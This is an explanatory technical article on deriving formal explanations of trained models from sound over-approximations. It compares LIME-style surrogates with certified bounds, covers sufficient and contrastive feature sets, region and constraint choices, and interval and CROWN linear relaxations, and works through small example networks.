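# Explaining trained models through sound approximations: what is guaranteed and what is not

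## What it means to approximate a trained model soundly

A trained machine-learning model is a fixed function. It takes the features of an input, which are numbers such as pixel brightnesses, blood readings or word counts in an email, and returns a score for each of several classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Anyone with the model's parameters can compute its prediction for any input. Explaining why it makes that prediction is much harder, because a neural network (a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units) can pass thousands of features through millions of operations to compute the scores.

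Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe an explanation of a prediction as text or an image that shows how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she already knows. Ribeiro et al. also concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, which would defeat the purpose.

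Computation time is the other obstacle. Many useful explanations make a claim about every input in some region, and Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that proving such a claim about a neural network is NP-complete. In practice, the running time of an exact proof can increase very rapidly as the network grows. So people usually compute explanations on something simpler than the model, and how useful the result is depends on how the simpler object relates to the model.

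A *sampled surrogate* is a simple model fitted to the trained model's outputs at finitely many inputs. It returns a single number, which may be close to the trained model's output or far from it. A *sound approximation*, also called an over-approximation, instead returns a set or a pair of bounds that is certain to contain the trained model's output for every input in a stated region.

### Sufficient and minimal explanations

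Whether an approximation is good enough depends on what the explanation claims. The claim that formal work on explanation mostly studies concerns the *margin*, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. The prediction stands while the margin is positive. A set of features is a *sufficient explanation* if holding those features at their actual values keeps the prediction unchanged however the other features vary within the region. In symbols, for an explained input x, a region R and a set S of features, S is sufficient when

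margin(x′) > 0 for every x′ in R such that x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a weak abductive explanation. It is "weak" because the set may include unnecessary features. For example, the set of all features is always sufficient because it leaves nothing free to vary. A *minimal explanation* is a sufficient explanation that would stop being sufficient if any single feature were dropped.

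A network small enough to check by hand shows the definitions at work. It has three inputs, each between −1 and 1, and its margin is

g(x) = 0.6·x3 + ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5),

where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where g = 0.6 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.1, and the region is the whole cube of possible inputs. Taken together, the two ReLU terms equal 0 when x1 + x2 is negative, rise with the sum until it reaches 0.5, and stay at 0.5 from there on. So x1 and x2 jointly contribute something between 0 and 0.5, while x3 contributes between −0.6 and 0.6.

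With x3 fixed at 1, the margin cannot fall below 0.6, so {x3} is sufficient. If x1 and x2 are fixed at 1 but x3 drops to −1, the margin is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and the prediction flips, so {x1, x2} is not sufficient. Neither is {x1}, {x2} or the empty set, because each allows the same input. Every sufficient set must therefore contain x3, and {x3} is the only minimal explanation.

A prediction can have more than one minimal explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, explains the prediction of a different three-input network, with inputs between 0 and 4, at (1, 1, 3). It shows that the first and third features together are a minimal explanation. A short calculation on its formulas shows that the other two pairs are also minimal, because any two features determine the prediction and no single one does. "Minimal" means only that no feature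 in the set can be dropped, so a minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. Boumazouza and colleagues describe a case in which {x2, x3} is minimal although {x1} alone would also do.

### The sampled surrogate

The best-known sampled surrogate is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues. LIME first represents the input as a list of components that are present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It makes many altered copies by switching off random components, obtains the model's output for each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Then it fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to those outputs by least squares. Formally, it looks for the simple model that minimises unfaithfulness plus complexity. LIME needs only the trained model's outputs. With 5,000 samples, explaining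 a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

The same fit is easy to work out for the three-input network. Suppose the samples are uniform over the cube and count equally, and the features keep their numerical values (a simplification of LIME, which uses presence and absence). Then the inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1/3. As the number of samples grows, the least-squares intercept approaches the average of g, and the weight on each feature approaches three times the average of the product of g and that feature.

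The weight on x3 is 0.6, since g is already linear in x3. For the rest, write s = x1 + x2 and h(s) for the joint contribution of the two ReLU terms. The sum s has density (2 − |s|)/4 between −2 and 2, which gives

- average of h = 0.052 (from s between 0 and 0.5) + 0.141 (from s above 0.5) = 0.193;
- average of h·s = 0.017 + 0.141 = 0.158, half of which belongs to x1 and half to x2, so that each weight is 3 × 0.079 = 0.236.

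The surrogate is therefore about

0.193 + 0.236·x1 + 0.236·x2 + 0.6·x3.

With x3 held at 1, the surrogate's lowest value is 0.193 − 0.473 + 0.6 = 0.320, which is positive, so {x3} is sufficient for the surrogate as well as for the model. With x1 and x2 held at 1, the surrogate's lowest value is 0.193 + 0.473 − 0.6 = +0.065 (the last digit depends on rounding), at (1, 1, −1). This is also positive, so {x1, x2} is a second minimal explanation for the surrogate. But it is not sufficient for the model, whose true margin at that input is −0.1.

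LIME produces weights, with no claim of sufficiency, so the error is in the inference from the surrogate to the model. Researchers have made that inference, however. Boumazouza and colleagues note that earlier work, some of it by Boumazouza, used surrogates to compute formal explanations of complex models. The reasoning is valid for the surrogate, but, as they also note, the guarantee does not necessarily carry over to the original model.

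The usual quality checks can miss this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues propose to estimate faithfulness on the same samples that the fit used, and later practice differs mainly in the choice of statistic. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for, on data generated around the explained input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root-mean-square error on 50,000 synthetic samples. On the three-input network, the linear surrogate has an R² of about 0.92 and a root-mean-square error of about 0.11, against margins that run from −0.6 to 1.1, which most people would call a good fit. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines an approximation of the black box on a region as a model that nearly minimises some measure of error there, and an explanation as such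 a model with low complexity. Unless the chosen measure is itself a worst case, it can be small even when the error at particular inputs is large, and a single counterexample refutes a claim of sufficiency.

This failure can be avoided. Wherever x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, the margin is exactly 0.5 + 0.6·x3, so a fit that gives nearly all its weight to samples close to (1, 1, 1) would approach that formula and correctly reject {x1, x2}. The same formula predicts 1.1 at (−1, −1, 1), where the true margin is 0.6. The user has to choose how large a region the fit should cover, and a good score on the samples does not show that the choice was right for the claim.

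Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) give a larger example in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) on a dataset of animals and used Anchor, a sampling-based method that returns a rule where LIME returns weights, to explain the prediction "reptile" for a pit viper. Anchor's rule was that an animal with no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. On two of their five datasets, more than 99% of Anchor's explanations failed for some possible input, and on two others more than 80% did. Those figures count every combination of feature values as a possible input, including animals that could not exist, which is a harsher standard than a local method is meant to meet.

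### The sound approximation

For each input in the region, a sound approximation gives a lower and an upper bound on the true output, or some other set that always contains it. An approximation that is only close on average doesn't guarantee this. Bassan and colleagues use a smaller, sound "abstract" network that returns an interval for each class instead of the single number the original network returns. They count a set of features as sufficient on the abstract network when the lower bound for the predicted class is at least the upper bound for every other class, whatever values the free features take.

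A set that is proved sufficient on the approximation is also sufficient for the model. Let L(x′) be a lower bound on the margin g(x′) for every x′ in the region. If L(x′) > 0 at every input in the region that agrees with x on the set S, then g(x′) > 0 at those inputs too, so S is sufficient for the model. A set proved sufficient in this way is called an *abstract explanation*.

A negative L(x′), however, does not determine the sign of the true margin at x′, which may be negative or well above zero. Bassan and colleagues state that a set that fails on the abstract network may either pass or fail on the original. An abstract explanation may therefore be larger than the original network requires, even when no feature can be dropped from it on the abstract network.

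The terms for these properties come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call a tool *sound* if every property it establishes is true of the program's actual executions. A *complete* tool also proves every true property. An incomplete one sometimes fails to prove a true property and raises a *false alarm*. By Rice's theorem, no tool can be sound, complete and fully automatic for all programs. Complete verifiers do exist for ReLU networks, which are simpler than programs in general, but Urban and Miné reported in 2021 that these verifiers generally needed several hours for networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons.

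A sound approximation can err only by including outputs that the model cannot produce, and the fewer of these it includes, the greater its *precision*. An approximation that returned "somewhere between minus infinity and plus infinity" for every input would be sound but would prove nothing. Urban and Miné illustrate the trade-off between precision and compactness with a program variable. Keeping only its lowest and highest possible values makes the record very compact, but one can then no longer prove that the variable never equals 4 if 4 lies between them.

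### Correct by construction, or checked afterwards

There are two ways to make an approximation sound. One is to fit it freely and then prove a bound on its error. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) does this for dynamical systems, using a small neural network to approximate a system's equations. After training, a solver searches the whole region for an input at which the network and the equations differ by more than a stated tolerance. If it finds one, training resumes with that input included. If an exhaustive search finds none, the error is proved to be within the tolerance throughout the region. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) uses the same method and notes that the tolerance can be set to the largest error seen in training, which is only a guess until the search confirms it.

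The linear surrogate from the three-input network can be checked the same way by hand. The difference between the surrogate and g depends only on s = x1 + x2, and it is linear between consecutive points s = −2, 0, 0.5 and 2. Its extremes must therefore be among its values at those points, which are −0.280, +0.193, −0.189 and +0.165. So the surrogate is within 0.28 of g over the whole cube, and the band "surrogate ± 0.28" is a sound approximation of the network there.

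| Input | True margin | Surrogate | Band (± 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.265 | 0.985 to 1.545 |
| (1, 1, −1) | −0.1 | 0.065 | −0.215 to 0.345 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.320 | 0.040 to 0.600 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −0.6 | −0.880 | −1.160 to −0.600 |

With x3 held at 1, the band's lower edge never drops below 0.040, so {x3} is proved sufficient. With x1 and x2 held at 1, the lower edge reaches −0.215, so the false claim about {x1, x2} can no longer be proved. Precision also matters. If the check had established only ± 0.4, a true but looser bound, the lower edge at (−1, −1, 1) would be −0.08, and the proof for {x3} would fail because of an input whose true margin is 0.6. An input like this, which violates the claim on the approximation but not on the model, is a *spurious counterexample*.

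In some cases the check can use a tolerance of zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes an algorithm by Emine and colleagues that prunes an ensemble of decision trees without changing its prediction on any input. The algorithm builds a smaller ensemble, searches for an input where the two ensembles disagree, adds that input as a constraint, and repeats until no disagreement is left. The survey also reports later variants that require agreement only on inputs resembling the data, which allows more compression but narrows the guarantee.

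Checking an approximation afterwards requires reasoning about the original model over the whole region, which is the heavy computation the approximation was meant to avoid. The alternative is to make the approximation *correct by construction*, which means that each step that builds it preserves containment. If the set going into a layer of the network contains the true values, so does the set coming out. The finished approximation is then sound without any later test against the model. Urban and Miné explain that one has to trust the mathematical description of the original program, and every abstraction derived from it inherits soundness. They add that people usually do the supporting proofs on paper and that an implementation can have bugs, so software that uses a correct-by-construction method can still be unsound.

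"Correct" here describes only how the approximation relates to the model. A sound approximation of a badly trained model still contains that model's outputs, and an explanation derived from it explains a bad prediction.

### Origins

The general theory is older than the models. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, gave a unified account of how to analyse programs by approximating what they compute. Industry later adopted their framework. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, an analyser that combines more than 40 kinds of abstraction to prove that aircraft software has no run-time errors. It handles programs of up to a few million lines and raises very few false alarms.

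*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) called for bringing such methods to learned components in its first version, from July 2016. One of the five principles in the 2017 text is to develop abstractions of machine-learning components and explanations from them. Explanation was mainly a means to verification, because a learner that explained its predictions would be easier to model and so easier to verify. The paper also called for "correct-by-construction" design, meaning that the AI system itself should meet its specification, a much more ambitious aim than soundly approximating an existing system.

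Work on formal explanation soon reversed that relation and used verification tools to produce explanations. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) used abduction, which looks for hypotheses that would entail an observation. The observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the actual values of the features. They encoded a neural network exactly as a set of constraints and had a solver test whether a subset of the feature values still entailed the prediction. Finding a minimal explanation took one test per feature, while finding a smallest one could take exponentially many. Because the method used no approximation, it needed all the computation that exact reasoning about the full network requires.

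Sound approximation was used to verify neural networks before it was used to explain them. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) replaced a network with a smaller one, built so that any property proved for the small network also holds for the large one. Bassan and colleagues applied the idea to explanations in 2025 and believed they were the first to use this form of abstraction for that purpose. In 2026, Boumazouza and colleagues derived abstract explanations directly from linear bounds on the network's output. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, by Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), describes abstract interpretation as the most popular framework for analysing realistic deep networks efficiently, and devotes a chapter to explanation.

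## Choosing the claim and the inputs it covers

Anyone deriving an explanation from a sound approximation has to choose a claim about the model and the inputs it should cover before computing any bounds. A proof guarantees only that claim, and only for those inputs, so a poor choice of either can produce an explanation that is correct but of little use.

### What an explanation can claim

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, uses a toy model that decides whether an animal is a dolphin by applying a list of rules in order. An animal with gills is not a dolphin. Otherwise, an animal with many teeth is a dolphin. Otherwise, an animal of length 4 is not a dolphin, and any other animal is. The prediction to explain is that an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5 is a dolphin.

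Gills and length together are a sufficient explanation here, because the model predicts "dolphin" for any animal with no gills and a length of 5, whatever its teeth and beak are like. A *contrastive set* is a set of features whose change can flip the prediction while all the other features keep their actual values. Gills alone form such a set. Length alone does too, because a length of 4 would have flipped the prediction. Someone refused a loan will often care more about a contrastive set than a sufficient explanation, since it identifies what would have to be different. Marques-Silva connects contrastive sets with research on "actionable recourse", which looks for changes that would reverse a decision.

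A rule can cover a whole region of inputs rather than one particular input. For example, "Anything with gills is not a dolphin" is true of every animal this model could receive. One can also score each feature's influence on the prediction and prove lower and upper bounds on that score.

A model that returns a number, such as a price, has no class to preserve, so *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) replaces "the class stays the same" with "the output changes by at most δ". The user also has to choose δ, and a large δ makes almost any set of features sufficient.

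### How contrastive sets and sufficient explanations fit together

As before, a set S is sufficient for an input x and a region R when the margin stays positive at every input in R that agrees with x on S. A set Y is contrastive when

margin(x′) ≤ 0 for some x′ in R such that x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside Y.

A tie between two classes counts as a change here. If Y consists of all the features outside S, then Y is a contrastive set exactly when S is not sufficient.

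A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If S shares no feature with some contrastive set Y, then all of Y can vary while S stays fixed, so the prediction can change and S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, the features outside S form a contrastive set that shares no feature with S. A set that shares an element with every set in a collection is a *hitting set* of that collection. The minimal explanations are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and the same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, prove this duality for regions limited by distance and trace the original result to research on diagnosing faulty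 systems. In the dolphin example, the minimal contrastive sets are {gills} and {length}. A set must contain both features to hit both of these, so {gills, length} is the only minimal explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues use this duality to search for a smallest explanation. They take the smallest set that hits every contrastive set found so far and test whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the counterexample yields another contrastive set to hit, and the search repeats. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes algorithms that list both kinds of set within a given distance and derive feature importance scores from the lists.

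A contrastive claim needs an actual input at which the model's prediction changes, and a negative lower bound from a sound approximation does not provide one. On the three-input network, the spurious counterexample at (−1, −1, 1) makes {x1, x2} look contrastive, but changing only x1 and x2 cannot flip the prediction. Checking a suspected counterexample takes only one run of the model on that input. The model's prediction does flip at (1, 1, −1), so {x3} is contrastive on the whole cube.

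Robustness researchers call such an input an *adversarial example*, which they define as an input within a distance ε of the original that the model classifies differently. As Huang and Marques-Silva point out, the features in which an adversarial example differs from the original form a contrastive set within that distance, and for every such set, at least one adversarial example differs from the original only in features from that set. A set of features is therefore a sufficient explanation if fixing them at their original values leaves no adversarial example within ε. A tool that can search exhaustively for adversarial examples with chosen features held fixed can also compute explanations.

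### The whole domain or a ball around the input

In their 2018 work, Ignatiev and colleagues used the whole input domain as the region, so the free features could take any value. A narrower choice is a ball of radius ε around the explained input. Under the usual measure of distance, no feature in the ball may move by more than ε. The choice of region matters even for the three-input network. This table is calculated from the formula for the network's margin, with the explained input at (1, 1, 1). At ε = 2 the ball covers the whole cube.

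| Radius ε | Minimal explanations | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | the empty set | none |
| 1 to just under 1.625 | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} | {x1, x2, x3} |
| 1.625 to just under 11/6 (about 1.83) | {x3}, {x1, x2} | {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} |
| 11/6 to 2 | {x3} | {x3} |

At ε = 1.5, each input can fall as low as −0.5. With x1 held at 1, the sum x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, so the ReLU terms contribute at least 0.5 and the margin is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. {x1} is therefore sufficient. At ε = 1.7, x2 and x3 can both fall to −0.7, where the ReLU terms contribute only 0.3 and the margin is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. {x1} is then no longer sufficient, but {x1, x2} is. From ε = 11/6 on, {x1, x2} is not sufficient either, which leaves {x3}, the same answer as on the whole cube.

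A set that is sufficient on one region is also sufficient on any smaller region inside it, but may not be sufficient on a larger one. So as the region grows, the smallest explanation either stays the same size or gets larger. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a set that is contrastive at one radius remains contrastive at every larger radius, though it may stop being minimal. They also remark, without proof, that the number of minimal explanations never falls as ε increases. The table gives a counterexample, in which the number falls from three to two to one.

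An explanation may need more features when it must hold over more inputs. In their example, a model with three unbounded inputs predicts class 1 when x1 is between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. At (1, 1, 1), if the inputs can change by at most 1 in total, fixing x1 is enough to guarantee class 1, because 4·x1 stays at 4 and x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3. Over the whole domain, changing any one feature enough can flip the prediction, so a sufficient explanation must include all three.

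A proof on a ball gives no information about inputs outside it. For example, {x1} can be sufficient at ε = 1.5 even though the prediction flips at (1, 1, −1), where x1 keeps its original value, because that point is outside the ball. At the smaller radii in the table, below ε = 1, the model is robust, so no feature needs to be fixed and the explanation is empty. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't show which features matter.

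The effect of a given radius also depends on how distance is measured. If ε = 1.5 limits the sum of the three changes instead of each one separately, the margin of the three-input network never falls below 0.2, and the minimal explanation shrinks from a single feature to the empty set.

Published experiments use small values of the radius ε. Boumazouza and colleagues used ε = 0.05 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and ε = 0.01 on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They chose these values to match VeriX+, an earlier tool for computing explanations, so that they could compare the two methods directly. They averaged their results only over images for which the network is not robust, which leaves out the cases where the explanation would be empty. Huang and Marques-Silva used 0.05 and 0.1 on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs, and found that the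 larger radius took more computing time. They think the right ε depends on how much the explanation should cover, or on how robust the prediction needs to be.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, a change of 0.05 is about 13 steps and a change of 0.01 is between two and three. Regions of this size cover faint noise. A sticker on a traffic sign or a missing stroke in a digit changes some pixels by far more, so an explanation computed at these radii does not apply to either. Using the baseline's ε makes comparisons between tools fair, but that is a weak reason for anyone else to adopt the same value.

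### Inputs that never occur

Both kinds of region contain inputs that never occur in practice. The whole domain of a medical model may include pregnant men, and a ball around a photograph includes every possible pattern of faint noise. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) explains that a sufficient explanation that also covers impossible inputs is still correct, but may be longer than necessary. The problem is worse for a contrastive set, because the only input that justifies it may be impossible.

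They respond by adding domain knowledge as a constraint and counting only inputs that satisfy it. In the two definitions above, this replaces R with the part of R where the constraint holds. The duality still holds if the explained input satisfies the constraint. Yu and colleagues prove that every minimal explanation found without constraints contains one that is minimal with them, and every minimal contrastive set found with constraints contains one that is minimal without them. So constraints tend to shorten sufficient explanations and lengthen contrastive ones.

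Yu and colleagues use a rule list for a simplified income dataset to show how a constraint on the inputs can change an explanation. The list predicts at least $50,000 for anyone married, then less than $50,000 for any man who is not a husband, and at least $50,000 for everyone else. For a separated man listed as "not in family", it predicts less than $50,000, and the minimal explanation is his marital status, relationship and sex. Marital status alone is a contrastive set, since changing it to "married" flips the prediction. But in their small sample, every man listed as "not in family" is separated. Under this constraint, relationship and sex are sufficient without marital status, and marital status alone is no longer contrastive because changing only that feature would violate the constraint.

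Yu and colleagues then give marital status and relationship together as the new contrastive set. With this one constraint, the set is not minimal, because changing the relationship to "husband" is enough by itself. That change produces a separated husband, but they also extract a rule from the same data that husbands are married. Adding that rule makes their set minimal. Someone writing constraints by hand can easily exclude one absurd input and miss another.

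In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), Gorji and Rubin give a similar example about student admissions. A model selects a student for an interview, and the only minimal explanation is that she took courses P and A and did not take L. But P is a prerequisite for A, so P adds nothing once A is in the explanation. Sampled surrogates have the same problem. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues explained a prediction about a bank's client with and without rules such as "a student is unmarried and under 35". Adding the rules changed two of the five most important features.

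Yu and colleagues extracted the constraints automatically from 62 versions of 24 datasets, keeping only if-then rules with no exception in the training data. On held-out data, the rules were about 99% accurate on average. In one experiment, with rule lists as the models, using the constraints reduced the average size of the smallest explanation from 7.46 features to 3.65. Yu and colleagues also report that using background knowledge to exclude impossible inputs can significantly improve the measured correctness of the sampling methods Anchor, LIME and SHAP (which scores features by a method from game theory).

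A false constraint does more damage to a sufficient explanation than a missing one, because it removes real inputs from the region the guarantee covers. Leaving out a true constraint only makes the explanation longer than necessary. If an explanation relies on five rules that each fail on 1% of real inputs, up to 5% of real inputs could fall outside the guarantee. Yu and colleagues provide an algorithm that identifies which rules an explanation used, so that a person can reject the doubtful ones. Such a check seems close to essential when the rules come from data.

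Constraints can also change what an explanation describes. In another example from Yu and colleagues, a model predicts 1 when at least two of three yes-or-no features a, b and c are present. At an input with a and b but not c, the minimal explanation is {a, b}. If we add the constraint that a and b are both present whenever c is absent, the absence of c becomes a minimal explanation by itself, although in the model the presence of c can only count in favour of the prediction. The proof is valid, but it depends mostly on a regularity in the data, and a reader who takes the explanation as a description of how the model works will wrongly conclude that the absence of c favours the prediction.

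The constraints are hard to write down for images because no short list of rules separates photographs from other arrays of pixels. A small ball around a real image avoids the most absurd inputs, but it covers very little of the input space.

### The model and the world

Whichever region is chosen, the guarantee covers what the model predicts, not whether the prediction is correct. The models that Yu and colleagues explained had average test accuracies between 76% and 80%, so on average they were wrong on about 20% to 24% of test inputs.

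The rule list in the income example also makes a wrong prediction. It predicts that a never-married manual worker in the sample earns less than $50,000, because he is a man and not a husband, but he earns at least that much. His marital status, relationship and sex provably guarantee this prediction for every input that shares them, even though it is wrong for him. Contrastive sets need the same care when people use them as advice. Changing "never married" to "married" would flip the model's prediction for this man, but getting married would not change his salary.

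## Building bounds that always contain the model's output

Proving that a set of features is sufficient requires a lower bound on the margin that holds for every input in the region that matches the explained input on those features. There are usually infinitely many such inputs, so running the model on each one is impossible. The standard method instead passes the whole set of inputs through the network at once, layer by layer, and keeps a simple description of where the values can be after each layer.

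### From one layer to the whole network

Write the network as a chain of layers f₁, f₂, …, f_K, each of which takes the previous layer's values as its input. For each layer, suppose there is a rule T_k that turns a set A of possible inputs to the layer into a set T_k(A) of possible outputs. The rule is sound if it meets the *containment condition*:

f_k(v) is in T_k(A) for every v in A.

Singh and colleagues call such a rule a sound abstract transformer.

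If every layer's rule is sound, the chain of rules is sound too. Let A₀ be a set that contains all the inputs of interest, and let A_k = T_k(A_{k−1}) for each of the K layers. Take any input x in A₀. If its values after k − 1 layers are in A_{k−1}, then by the containment condition its values after k layers are in A_k. Applying this step K times shows that A_K contains the network's output for every input of interest.

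The proof treats each layer separately, so adding a new type of layer to a verifier requires proving only one new rule. The proof also allows several rules for the same layer. Each rule gives a set that contains the true values, so the intersection of those sets contains them too.

For an explanation, A₀ is usually a box. Each feature in the candidate set is fixed at its actual value, and each free feature has the interval that the region allows. If the region is not a box, A₀ can be a box that contains it. For example, the set of images scaled by up to 2% has no simple shape, so Singh and colleagues compute an interval for each pixel. The same method works for a region narrowed by domain constraints. The box then includes some inputs that the constraints rule out, which makes the bounds less precise but still sound.

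### Interval bounds

The simplest description is one interval per unit. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, give the two rules that a ReLU network needs. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs plus a constant. If input i is between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lower bound on the sum b + Σ wᵢxᵢ is

b + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over the positive weights) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over the negative weights),

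and the upper bound swaps l and u. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it takes the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

Take the three-input network with x3 held at 1 and with x1 and x2 free between −1 and 1. The first ReLU receives x1 + x2, which is between −2 and 2, so its output is between 0 and 2. The second receives x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is between −2.5 and 1.5, so its output is between 0 and 1.5. The margin is 0.6 plus the first output minus the second, so the lower bound is

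0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9.

The true minimum is 0.6. The bound is sound, but it cannot prove that {x3} is sufficient.

Holding x1 at 1 as well does not help. The sum x1 + x2 is now between 0 and 2, but the first ReLU's output can still range from 0 to 2 and the second's from 0 to 1.5, so the lower bound is again −0.9.

A value of −0.9 would require the first ReLU to return 0, which happens only when x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and the second to return 1.5, which happens only when x1 + x2 = 2. No input satisfies both conditions. Each interval is exact for its own unit, but the intervals don't show how the units vary together. Singh and colleagues identify this loss of dependencies as the reason intervals are imprecise even for affine layers, where each separate interval is as tight as possible.

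At the last layer, bounding the difference between two scores can prove more than bounding each score separately. Singh and colleagues analyze a network with two inputs and two outputs at the point (0.3, 0.4), where each input may move by up to 0.3. Intervals place the predicted class's score between 0.6 and 2.3 and the other score between −1.3 and 1.6. These intervals overlap, so comparing them doesn't prove that the prediction is stable. The margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the other, simplifies to 1.5 − p + 2q, where p and q are the outputs of the network's two hidden ReLUs. Since p lies between 0.1 and 1.3 and q between 0 and 0.5, the margin is at least 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2, which proves the prediction stable.

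*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) recommends in a footnote subtracting the two classes' last-layer weights first and then bounding the result. The test that Bassan and colleagues apply to their abstract network compares separate intervals for each class, so it can miss proofs that subtracting first would find.

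### Linear bounds

A *linear relaxation* bounds the network's output from below and above by linear functions of the input, which keeps track of the dependencies that intervals lose. Affine layers are already linear, so only the ReLUs need to be approximated. Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN, the best-known method of this kind.

Suppose a ReLU's input z is certain to be between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u ≤ 0 it returns 0. Both are linear, so they cause no error. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is *unstable*, because it bends somewhere inside the range. CROWN then uses two lines:

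α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u / (u − l))·(z − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord joining the ReLU's values at l and u. ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this chord. The lower line, α·z, passes through the origin. It never rises above the ReLU, because α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

To bound the margin from below, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs. CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is sound. Each replacement never raises its term, so the new sum is never above the old one.

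The result is a linear function of the values that enter the last ReLU layer. Those values are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes the formulas for them and collects terms. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLU outputs, and CROWN repeats the step back to the first layer. It then has a linear function of the network's inputs that never exceeds the margin in the region. The minimum of this function over a box is easy to find, because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end.

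For the three-input network with x3 at 1, write s = x1 + x2. Both ReLUs are unstable. The first has a positive weight, so its lower line α·s replaces it. The second has a negative weight and a range from −2.5 to 1.5, so its chord replaces it. The chord has slope 1.5/4 = 0.375 and equals 0.375·(s − 0.5 + 2.5) = 0.375·s + 0.75. Therefore

margin ≥ 0.6 + α·s − 0.375·s − 0.75 = −0.15 + (α − 0.375)·s.

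With α = 0.375, the terms in s cancel and the bound is −0.15 everywhere. This is much better than −0.9 but still not positive, so {x3} remains unproved.

If x1 is also held at 1, s is between 0 and 2. The first ReLU's input is never negative, so the ReLU returns s. The second's input is between −0.5 and 1.5, and its chord is 0.75·s. The margin is then at least 0.6 + s − 0.75·s = 0.6 + 0.25·s, which has a minimum of 0.6 at s = 0. This bound equals the true minimum and proves that {x1, x3} is sufficient.

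The table gives the bounds on both sides. CROWN computes upper bounds in the same way, with the roles of the two lines exchanged.

| Held at 1 | True margin | Intervals | Linear, best slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 0.6 to 1.1 | −0.9 to 2.6 | −0.15 to 1.85 |
| x1, x3 | 0.6 to 1.1 | −0.9 to 2.6 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| x1, x2 | −0.1 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.1 |

In a deeper network, CROWN needs a range [l, u] for every ReLU's input before it can draw the lines. These ranges must also be sound, because if one were too narrow, the ReLU could rise above its "upper" line outside that range, invalidating the proof. Intervals can supply the ranges, but CROWN usually gets tighter ones by running the same backward procedure from each unit, starting with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of m²n³ operations in total. Their code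 bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

The method extends to other activation functions if we can find a line above and a line below each function. Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords for the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes a more general way to find such lines. Its method verified more test cases than a leading version of CROWN, even for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which that version has a specially designed relaxation.

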